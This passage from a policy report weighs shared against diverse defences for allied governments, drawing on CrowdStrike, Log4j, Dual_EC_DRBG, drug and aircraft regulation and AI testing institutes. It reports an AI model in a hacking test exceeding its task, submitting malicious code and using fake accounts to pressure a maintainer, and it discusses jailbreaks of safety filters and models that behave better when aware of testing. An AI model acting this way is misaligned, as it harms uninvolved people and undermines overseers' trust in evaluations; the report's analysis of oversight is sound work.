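Sharing a supplier also helped with the repair. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected every computer that had not yet received it. One team of engineers found the cause for everybody, and about 99% of the usual number of machines were online again within ten days. Having to fix each crashed computer by hand slowed the recovery. The $5.4 billion figure leaves out any break-ins Falcon had prevented, so we can't use it to judge whether customers would have been better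 off with ten smaller suppliers.

CrowdStrike's customers could have had much of the benefit of diversity without changing supplier. CrowdStrike already let them keep some computers one or two versions behind on the program, but not on the pattern files. It now sends those files to small groups of machines first. If it had sent the July file to only 1% of the machines it hit, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Ten countries that share an AI filter could do the same by letting one country install each update a day before the others.

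### One library in thousands of products

Log4j is a free software library that keeps a record of what other programs do. A serious flaw in it, soon named Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw to a feature that the library's volunteers accepted in July 2013. If attackers could get certain text into the record, Log4j might fetch a program of their choosing and run it. Log4j runs on all the common operating systems, so using a different one would not have helped.

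The flaw went unreported for eight years, although anyone could read the code. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it on 24 November 2021, and the volunteers released a fix 16 days later. By then the flaw had been public for a day and attackers were trying to exploit it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, more than 16 years of full-time work for one person. But the Board found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw.

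Repairing Log4j itself was much quicker than repairing the products that contained it. Google (2021) counted over 17,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java software, or about 4% of the total. A quarter of them had fixed versions by 19 December. In an earlier, broader count, most affected packages used Log4j only through another package, often several steps removed, and each step might need its own repair. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw.

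Because these products shared Log4j, one small team could write one fix for all of them. If thousands of companies had written their own logging code, attackers and defenders alike would have had to find each company's mistakes separately, and few companies would have had an Alibaba engineer checking their code for free. The worst problem was that no list existed of the products that contained Log4j, so many organisations spent the first days searching their own systems for it.

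The volunteers discussed the fix on a public website from 29 November, and the Board thought it a reasonable guess that someone had worked out the flaw from a test version of the repair, though it could not confirm this. Allied governments face the same risk when they repair a common tool in public, because the repair shows attackers what is wrong with every copy that has not yet been updated.

### A weakness in the standard itself

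CrowdStrike and the Log4j volunteers made honest mistakes, but Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, probably contained a deliberate weakness. Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. The method became part of an international ISO standard in 2005 and a NIST standard in 2006.

It uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which the standard specifies. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out which number somebody used is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it multiplies both points by *s* and uses the horizontal coordinates, written *x*( ), of the results:

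$$\text{output} = x(sQ), \qquad \text{next secret} = x(sP).$$

This is safe as long as nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. But suppose whoever chose them first picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person can recover the point *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.$$

The result gives the next secret, and with it every later number. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but a computer can quickly try the roughly 65,000 possibilities.

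Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007, but could not show that anyone knew *d*. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness. NIST advised against the generator that month and dropped it from the final standard in 2015. The company RSA Security had already made it the default in a widely used toolkit. In 2015, researchers found that an intruder had replaced *Q* in the software of Juniper Networks' firewalls, so a weakness that may have served one government's spies had become available to someone else.

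Ordinary testing could not have caught this. A laboratory that checked whether a product followed the standard would have passed it, because the problem was in the standard itself. A country that adopted the ISO version was no safer, since it contained the same design. The case is relevant to the Network's guidance, much of which comes from one American draft. It shows that other governments need to have their own experts examine a text before approving it, though it does not suggest that the American draft has a hidden purpose.

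Publishing the standard let outsiders find the weakness about a year after NIST issued it. NIST's document also contained three other generators, so users could have switched in 2007, but few had a reason to without an official warning.

The three cases suggest that repair time depends less on how many people share a component than on who is able and willing to change it. CrowdStrike controlled delivery of its file and withdrew it in 78 minutes. The Log4j volunteers wrote a fix quickly but could not install it on users' systems. NIST could have acted soon after the conference but took six years.

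### How much different operating systems share

The best evidence that diversity helps security comes from operating systems. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) used roughly 15 years of records from the US government's database of software flaws to count how many flaws affected more than one of 11 operating systems. Several combinations of systems shared very few. This is encouraging for an organisation that runs copies of an important service on, say, four different systems and can survive the loss of one. The choice of systems matters, though, because closely related ones, such as two versions of Windows, shared far more flaws.

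The study's database contains only reported flaws, and it may list one underlying mistake under separate entries for separate products. The study also provides little evidence about programs that run on top of the operating system. Four servers with four different operating systems could all have had Log4j on them. A mix of operating systems did offer some protection from the CrowdStrike update, which did not affect Mac or Linux computers.

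Running several systems is expensive, which led Bruce Schneier, one of the seven critics of Microsoft, to change his emphasis. In his 2010 essay *Software Monoculture*, he still called monocultures dangerous but thought the earlier argument had underestimated the cost of avoiding them. He wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is much safer than two run by people who know neither well. He also thought that two systems were little better than one, since South American potatoes got their protective diversity from hundreds of varieties.

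Schneier's other objection was that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. This objection weakens the comparison with potatoes, but it applies less to governments that share an AI filter. If ten countries send requests to the same hosted classifier with the same settings, there are no local differences to slow an attacker down.

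### A backup inside the common standard

A standard can include a backup, so that countries share both the main method and its replacement. In March 2025 NIST chose the encryption method HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, its main standard for protecting data against future quantum computers. ML-KEM's security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HQC's security depends on problems about error-correcting codes, which engineers first developed to repair garbled messages. A fast way to solve ML-KEM's problem would probably not solve HQC's.

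NIST still tells organisations to move to ML-KEM, because HQC needs more computing power and sends longer messages. Most users therefore don't have to run both methods every day, but they do need software that can switch between them, and practice in switching. If ML-KEM failed before they had installed the backup, they would have a remedy available but years of work ahead, as Log4j's users did.

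HAWK shows why defensive software still needs a backup after two years of expert review. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

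Nobody had deployed HAWK, and NIST had other candidates, so the discovery did little damage. The same discovery ten years later, with HAWK in millions of devices, would have been an emergency. Allied governments could choose common AI defences in the same way, through an open contest between designs that work differently, with a prize for breaking them and a runner-up kept ready for use.

### One filter or ten

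Suppose ten countries can either share one safety classifier, which filters requests and answers, or each use a different one. No classifier has yet stopped every determined attacker, so the choice depends on what happens after someone gets through.

A filter shared by ten countries is an attractive target for a criminal who wants to use AI for fraud in as many countries as possible. If a way past the filter costs *F* to find and earns *V* in each country, the attack is profitable when 10*V* is greater than *F*. If each country had an unrelated filter that also cost *F* to beat, an attack would be profitable only when *V* is greater than *F*. The shared filter therefore has to cost ten times as much to beat to deter the same criminal. Pooling the ten countries' budgets might achieve that, but nobody has shown that it would.

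The ten filters may not be unrelated, though. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, expects an attacker's effort to grow with the number of software variants, but not by the same amount each time. If a share *t* of the work on one filter carries over to every other, the cost of beating *n* filters is

$$F\,[\,1+(n-1)(1-t)\,].$$

If defeating one filter takes an attacker *F* of work, defeating ten takes 10*F* when none of the work carries over from one filter to the next, 5.5*F* when half does, and 1.9*F* when nine-tenths does. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so governments should not assume that buying filters from ten suppliers will force an attacker to do close to 10*F* of work.

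For dangers such as instructions for a nerve agent, however, one good filter is better than ten different ones of the same quality, because someone seeking the instructions needs only one answer from one model. If each of ten independent filters has a 10% chance of letting him through, he has a 65% chance of getting past at least one, compared with 10% if every country uses the same filter. A developer that serves all ten countries from one model would also have to maintain ten filters, and the information would be only as safe as the weakest one.

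Governments can still use diversity here if every country runs the same two classifiers, built in different ways, and a request has to pass both. As with two tests, the second classifier helps most if it rarely misses what the first one misses, and the two together block more harmless requests than one would. Because every country would have the same filters, an attacker could not look for the country with the weakest one.

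Common filters also make warnings more useful. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Application Communities*, proposed that copies of the same program should monitor for flaws together and alert the rest when one is attacked. If Norway notices a new way past a filter it shares with Canada, Canada can block it the same day. If their filters differ, Canada first has to find out whether its own has the same flaw. The governments that signed the Paris declaration have promised to share warnings and incident reports, which will help most where they use the same software.

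### Test software as a target

Testing tools such as Inspect and Moonshot also need protection, although they are not defences themselves. An institute may run them on computers that hold its private test questions and have access to unreleased models. Someone who slipped harmful code into an update could copy the questions or make a particular model look safer than it is, and either would be very useful to a hostile state. This would be a trust attack in Birman and Schneider's sense, because the institutes would install the code themselves.

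Open code helps because anyone can inspect it, but the Log4Shell flaw remained in open code for eight years. The tools also depend on many packages written by other people. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends better tools for making software bills of materials, which list every component in a program. If each institute kept such a list, it could check within minutes whether a newly discovered flaw affected its software.

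Deciding how quickly to install updates is harder. An institute that waits a week will avoid a harmful update if others notice the harm first, but during that week it will remain exposed to any flaw the update was meant to fix. Less than two hours after the Log4j flaw was disclosed, one company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable systems. CrowdStrike's experience shows the danger of updating too quickly. Its pattern files were meant to be fast, so they skipped the gradual rollout that its ordinary updates went through. A reasonable compromise is for two institutes to install urgent fixes immediately and the rest to follow within hours if nothing goes wrong.

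At least one institute could also keep a small, simple testing program of its own that shares as few components as possible with the main one, and use it to repeat a sample of every important test. If the two programs scored the same answers differently, somebody would have to find out why before the result went to ministers.

### The same few models looking for flaws

Defenders increasingly use AI to search software for flaws before attackers find them. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, in which systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. All the finalists missed the other nine. The systems also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, and the average cost was about $152 per task.

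If most defenders use the same few models, the flaws those models overlook will stay in all their software, and an attacker who uses a different model or works by hand may find them. The same models may also have helped write the software. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and every model made broadly the same errors. Today's models are much better at writing programs than the ones in that study, but a model that tends to make a certain kind of error may also tend to overlook it. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether models that build, defend and attack software all fail on the same cases.

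He thinks conventional tools can restore some independence. Some check code against fixed rules, some test it with random inputs, and some prove mathematically that it does what it should. These tools don't learn from the same data as language models, so they have different blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover. The HAWK case suggests that models and people also complement each other, since the model found in 60 hours what cryptographers had missed in two years. Cryptographers will also see weaknesses that models miss, although we can't tell how many from a single case.

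Allies can get most of the benefits of both shared and varied defences by using the same software but searching it for flaws with different tools. If Japan's tool finds a flaw that Britain's missed, one repair protects both countries. Unlike defending with different filters, searching with different tools does not give an attacker extra ways in, provided the countries keep their findings secret until the repair is ready.

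### Data on shared flaws and repair times

Three measurements would do most to settle whether countries should share their AI defences, and governments could start collecting them now.

The easiest figure to obtain is how often an attack that gets past one defence also works on another. Institutes could collect 100 successful attacks on one country's filter and test them confidentially on the other countries' filters. If 90 worked on every filter, keeping the filters separate would add little protection, and a common one would be cheaper and easier to repair. If only ten worked on any other filter, the true rate would probably be between 6% and 17%, and different filters would offer real protection against anyone who needed to beat them all.

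Governments also need to know how long each country remains exposed. If a defence has λ serious flaws a year and each stays open for *T* days after attackers learn of it, the country is exposed for about λ*T* days a year, provided those periods do not overlap. Suppose a common filter has four such flaws a year and a well-funded team closes each in ten days, while each national filter has six flaws a year and a smaller team takes 30 days to close each one. Every country would be exposed for 40 days a year with the common filter and 180 with its own. However, all ten countries would be exposed on the same 40 days with the common filter. If the national filters failed independently, all ten would be exposed at once for only about seven hours a year, although at least one would be exposed on almost every day.

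With these invented figures, the common filter is better for nearly every purpose except preventing simultaneous failure. If the national filters had only two flaws a year and their teams fixed them in five days, national filters would be better for almost everything except protecting secrets that a single breach can reveal. Real figures would have to count the days until the last important user installed the fix, because counting only until its release would have put Log4Shell at about one day.

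The third measurement compares the harm when several countries fail together with the harm when the same number fail one at a time. Ten hospitals that lose their computers in ten different weeks can each send patients to their neighbours, but if all ten lose their computers on the same morning, there may be nowhere to send patients. Tully and colleagues measured how many American hospitals went offline in July 2024 and for how long, but not what happened to the patients.

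Voluntary reports are unlikely to supply this evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which could question companies and see classified material, found no authoritative source on how often attackers had exploited Log4j, because many organisations did not record it and few had to report it. Allied governments could make such reporting a condition of using a common filter. For comparison, they would also need the same records from countries that built their own filters.

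## Does a second regulator catch what the first missed?

A country that accepts an ally's certificate misses anything that only a second test would have found. AI testing is too new to show how much that is. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and medical devices have decades of experience, and people who defend repeated checks usually cite thalidomide, the Boeing 737 MAX or PIP breast implants.

When a second authority does better than the first, the lesson for its allies depends on the reason. If it applied a stricter rule, they can copy the rule and keep accepting each other's certificates. If it was lucky, they have little to copy. If its reviewer read the same evidence with more care or different knowledge, the gain came from having a second reviewer, and mutual recognition would remove that gain.

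### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Companies later sold it in more than 40 countries, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 babies.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States. Under the law at the time, it could start selling unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA, found the safety evidence thin and returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The company kept resubmitting it. In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage. She asked the company about this, and by May she had also asked for evidence that the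 drug was safe in pregnancy. In November a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, connected the drug with birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it. Richardson-Merrell gave up its application the following March.

When thalidomide went on sale in West Germany and Britain, neither country required a government review of a drug's safety before sale. Kelsey's review in the United States was a check that nobody had done in either country. Much of the difference therefore came from what each country required, although people remember the case as a second regulator catching what others had missed.

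Canada is a fairer comparison because it did require companies to file safety evidence before selling a drug, and the same company applied there at about the same time. The Canadian reviewers raised no lasting objection. The drug was on sale from April 1961 until March 1962, three months after the German withdrawal, and more than 100 Canadian children were born with defects. Since the rules were similar and the applicant was the same, the reviewer is the best explanation for the different outcome.

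Kelsey was also lucky with the timing. She had not predicted the birth defects, and the proof arrived while she was waiting for better evidence on other points. If the company had sent a more convincing file in 1960, the 60 days would have run out about a year before Lenz's warning. She also learned from patients in a country that had allowed the drug earlier. A second AI tester will rarely have that advantage, because developers often release a model in many countries on the same day.

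### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and other authorities followed. Under their agreements with the United States, they examined selected features themselves and accepted the FAA's findings on the rest. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

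After the crashes, specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined the certification together. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019) found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the regulators as one complete system. Information about it was scattered across documents, some of which did not reflect later changes that made MCAS more powerful. A foreign authority reading the same documents would have had the same gaps in its information. According to press reports after the second crash, Brazil's authority had listed MCAS among the changes pilots needed to learn about, whereas the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual. But Brazil did not identify MCAS as dangerous, and other countries did not adopt its requirement.

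China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, two days before the FAA did. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The European agency waited until January 2021, after reviewing the flight controls as a whole and flying its own tests. Europe and Canada also let pilots switch off a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA did not allow.

The standards were much the same throughout, so the later differences came from the reviewers, but by then everyone knew where to look. It's hard to say whether a full European review in 2017 would have found the flaw. It could have done so only if the Europeans had demanded Boeing's underlying analysis of MCAS instead of relying on what the FAA had received.

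### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a private or public body approved by one member state can certify a medical device for sale in all of them. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified breast implants made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. At least 300,000 women in dozens of countries received them. In 2012, a British expert group under Bruce Keogh concluded that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was poisonous.

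The certifier TÜV Rheinland inspected the breast-implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of fraud each time. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules had not generally required certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the company's records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A second certifier following the same rules would probably have missed the fraud too. French government inspectors uncovered it in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures.

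The United States avoided the problem largely because its standard was different. It had restricted all silicone-filled implants since 1992, for reasons unrelated to PIP. The FDA had also inspected the PIP factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell implants filled with salt water, and sent the company a public warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. Although the letter concerned another product and did not mention industrial gel, it gave European authorities a good reason to visit the factory unannounced. They do not seem to have acted on it.

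The EU kept its single certificate but tightened the check behind it. Certifiers must now make a surprise visit at least once every five years. Surprise visits will probably do more against fraud than a second announced visit by a different body.

### What a second review costs

Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, after thalidomide, and new drugs began to reach American patients later than British patients. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs introduced in the two countries between 1962 and 1971 and found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Economists and doctors came to call this the "drug lag" and argued that it killed patients.

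Beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, provided evidence for both sides. When the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for survivors of heart attacks in 1981, it was expected to save at least 7,000 American lives a year. Critics multiplied this figure by the years of delay, which exaggerates the loss because the main trial showing that timolol saved such patients came out only in 1981. British patients took practolol, another beta-blocker, from 1970, but Americans never had it. It damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

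A simple calculation shows what a second review has to achieve. Let *q* be the share of products that are dangerous although the first regulator passed them, and *c* the chance that the second regulator catches one. If a catch prevents harm *H*, and each harmless product would have brought a benefit *B* per year during a delay of *T* years, the second review is worthwhile when

$$q\,c\,H > (1-q)\,B\,T.$$

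Suppose one approved product in 200 is dangerous and the second regulator catches half of those. A one-year delay is then worthwhile only if preventing the harm from one dangerous product is worth at least about 400 years of benefit from a harmless one. For a six-week delay, the threshold falls to about 46 years. Even a year's delay would be justified if the dangerous product were an AI model that could help somebody kill thousands of people, but six weeks would be too long if it only gave poor tax advice. This calculation leaves out testers' salaries and the harmless products that a second regulator blocks by mistake.

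Medicines regulators have reduced the delay without giving up the second decision. Since January 2024 the British regulator has had a faster route for drugs that one of seven trusted foreign regulators has already approved. It reads the other regulator's assessment instead of starting again, but can still refuse the drug. The World Health Organization calls this "reliance", as distinct from recognition, in which a country accepts another's decision. Since 2019 the FDA and several partners have reviewed some cancer drugs at the same time, comparing their questions as they go but deciding separately. AI institutes could use either reliance or simultaneous review once they have full reports to read. Testing a model at the same time would suit them best, because *T* would be close to zero.

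### The repetitions nobody remembers

President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. A reviewer who spends a year confirming that an ally's decision was right gets no such recognition, so a list of famous cases greatly overstates how often a second review finds something.

Two regulators reviewing the same drug usually reach the same decision. Kashoki and colleagues (2020), from the American and European medicines agencies, compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% of them at first and 98% in the end. Two final disagreements are few for the work of reviewing 107 applications twice, and the count doesn't show which agency was right. It also leaves out improvements that both agencies obtained by asking questions, and companies may prepare better evidence because they expect two reviews. Thalidomide and PIP suggest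 that most of the value of a second review comes from a few cases with very bad consequences, which a sample of 107 could easily miss.

### When the second tester can't get the model

An AI institute may have nothing to examine, whereas Kelsey had an application to read and European regulators could fly the 737 MAX themselves. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had, for the first time, left the UK's AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models.

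Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had sought a wider restriction, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to Anthropic's models, unless American testers had always finished before the British ones began.

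On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that AISI's access returned 17 days after the news of the request. The reversal came at least 32 days after Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1.

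For part of that time AISI could not have run its riskiest hacking tests anyway. It had paused them after AI agents acted against real people during a test in July, and it resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By early November the American centre had stopped publishing its assessments of particular systems. A British minister asking about a new American model in September might therefore have had neither a British test nor a detailed American one.

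The American request was understandable. If a new model can find flaws in government networks, it makes sense to fix them before more people can use the model, and AISI's incident shows that testing can be dangerous too. But this arrangement lets the first reviewer decide when, or whether, the second one starts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. The two governments could have addressed the security concern differently, for instance by letting British testers work on American computers.

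Buying access once a model is on sale, like any other customer, is only a partial substitute. On 1 December AISI published hacking tests of three OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). An ordinary customer can't switch them off, so it would mostly learn how well the safeguards work rather than what the model could do without them.

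A country without access may have to rely on an ally's test result without the inspections of foreign testers that support a Common Criteria certificate.

### An outside reader disagrees with Anthropic

A second reviewer can sometimes add something without testing the model. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed what Anthropic had published in August 2026 about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speed matters because AI that improves AI might advance faster than anyone can check it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

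Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version of Anthropic's report, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

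METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR applied Anthropic's threshold to Anthropic's figures, so neither a different standard nor luck explains the disagreement. The most likely explanation is that METR had no reason to prefer a number below two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

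METR's own estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true speed-up was above or below twofold. Brinsa reports that most of the team thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October as they had before late 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. In the benchmark analysis, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. METR's objection still holds, because it was mainly that the public wording left out a doubt stated in the private report.

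METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence but ran no tests of its own on the unreleased models. If a faulty grader had distorted Anthropic's benchmark scores, METR could have repeated the mistake, although it also saw internal training metrics and interviewed staff. Its review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the mid-July date its judgement applied to. A government that wanted to act on an early warning would need such a review much sooner.

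Others cannot easily check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. AISI would be an obvious third reader because it already handles secret material.

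Outside reviewers have not always had this much information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had also disagreed with Anthropic earlier in the year, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. These reviews happen only if the developer invites them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

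### Two investigations of one incident

AISI and Anthropic each investigated the July incident, in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

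Internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time. A sealed test would not have allowed the model to put pressure on a real stranger, so AISI's method contributed a lot to this discovery. AISI has since had to tighten its controls. If every institute now seals its tests in the same way, they will need convincing simulated websites and people to catch such behaviour again.

The two investigations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible reasons were better training and greater awareness of being tested, and only better training would make the models safer in real use. With only one investigation, governments might have taken the question as settled.

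### Britain and America test the same model

The most direct evidence would be cases in which the British and American institutes separately tested the same model and got different results. The clearest published case is from December 2024, when they reported on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private, and found that o1 did no better than the best comparison model. An official who read only the American result would have thought that hacking ability had improved.

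But the American lead was only four challenges, which could be chance. The institutes also used different questions and software, so nobody can tell whether the lead came from the method, the team or luck. Neither institute found a serious danger that the other had missed.

We learn even less from later work, because the institutes have mostly combined their results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint assessment of a Chinese model. The model scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Because the two institutes gave a single joint score, readers can't see whether they would have reached it separately.

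Their work on safeguards has the same limitation. Both institutes attacked several versions of the filters on Anthropic's Claude models and found ways past them, including disguised text and "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of request. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon doesn't attribute these findings to either institute. It credits the American centre alone with two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, but that is evidence about repeated testing only if British testers had searched the same parts of the product. OpenAI describes some of this work as joint testing. Pooling makes sense for repairing a product quickly, but it removes the evidence of what the second team added.

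### What the institutes should record

Allied institutes could find out what a second regulator's review adds by repeating tests in three ways and keeping the results separate. This would let them distinguish between explanations that can't be separated in the historical cases.

| Repetition | What changes | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The first institute runs its own test again | Nothing | Chance |
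| The second institute runs the first one's test | The testers | A difference in skill or judgement |
| The second institute runs its own test | The testers and the method | A difference in method, if the other two repetitions agree with the original |

Each institute should record its verdict before it sees the other's, and a third institute should try to reproduce any new danger before it counts. The record should include how long each repeated test took, what it cost and whether anybody acted on the result. Above all, it should include every repeated test that found nothing. A record of completed tests alone would cover only cooperative developers, who may have the least to hide, so it should also list the tests that an institute wanted to run but couldn't because it had no access to the model.

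If 60 second tests found no new serious danger, governments could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such tests would find one. If 100 second tests found five, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. Either result would help officials decide whether to repeat routine tests. They would need about 300 tests with no new finding to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, which could take many years. Even a 1% chance of finding a danger that might kill thousands of people could justify the expense of a second test, so the decision would still depend partly on judgement.

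The institutes could start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can withhold from an ally. In April 2026 the American centre tested one of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the best models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. AISI could repeat that test and then run its own tests.
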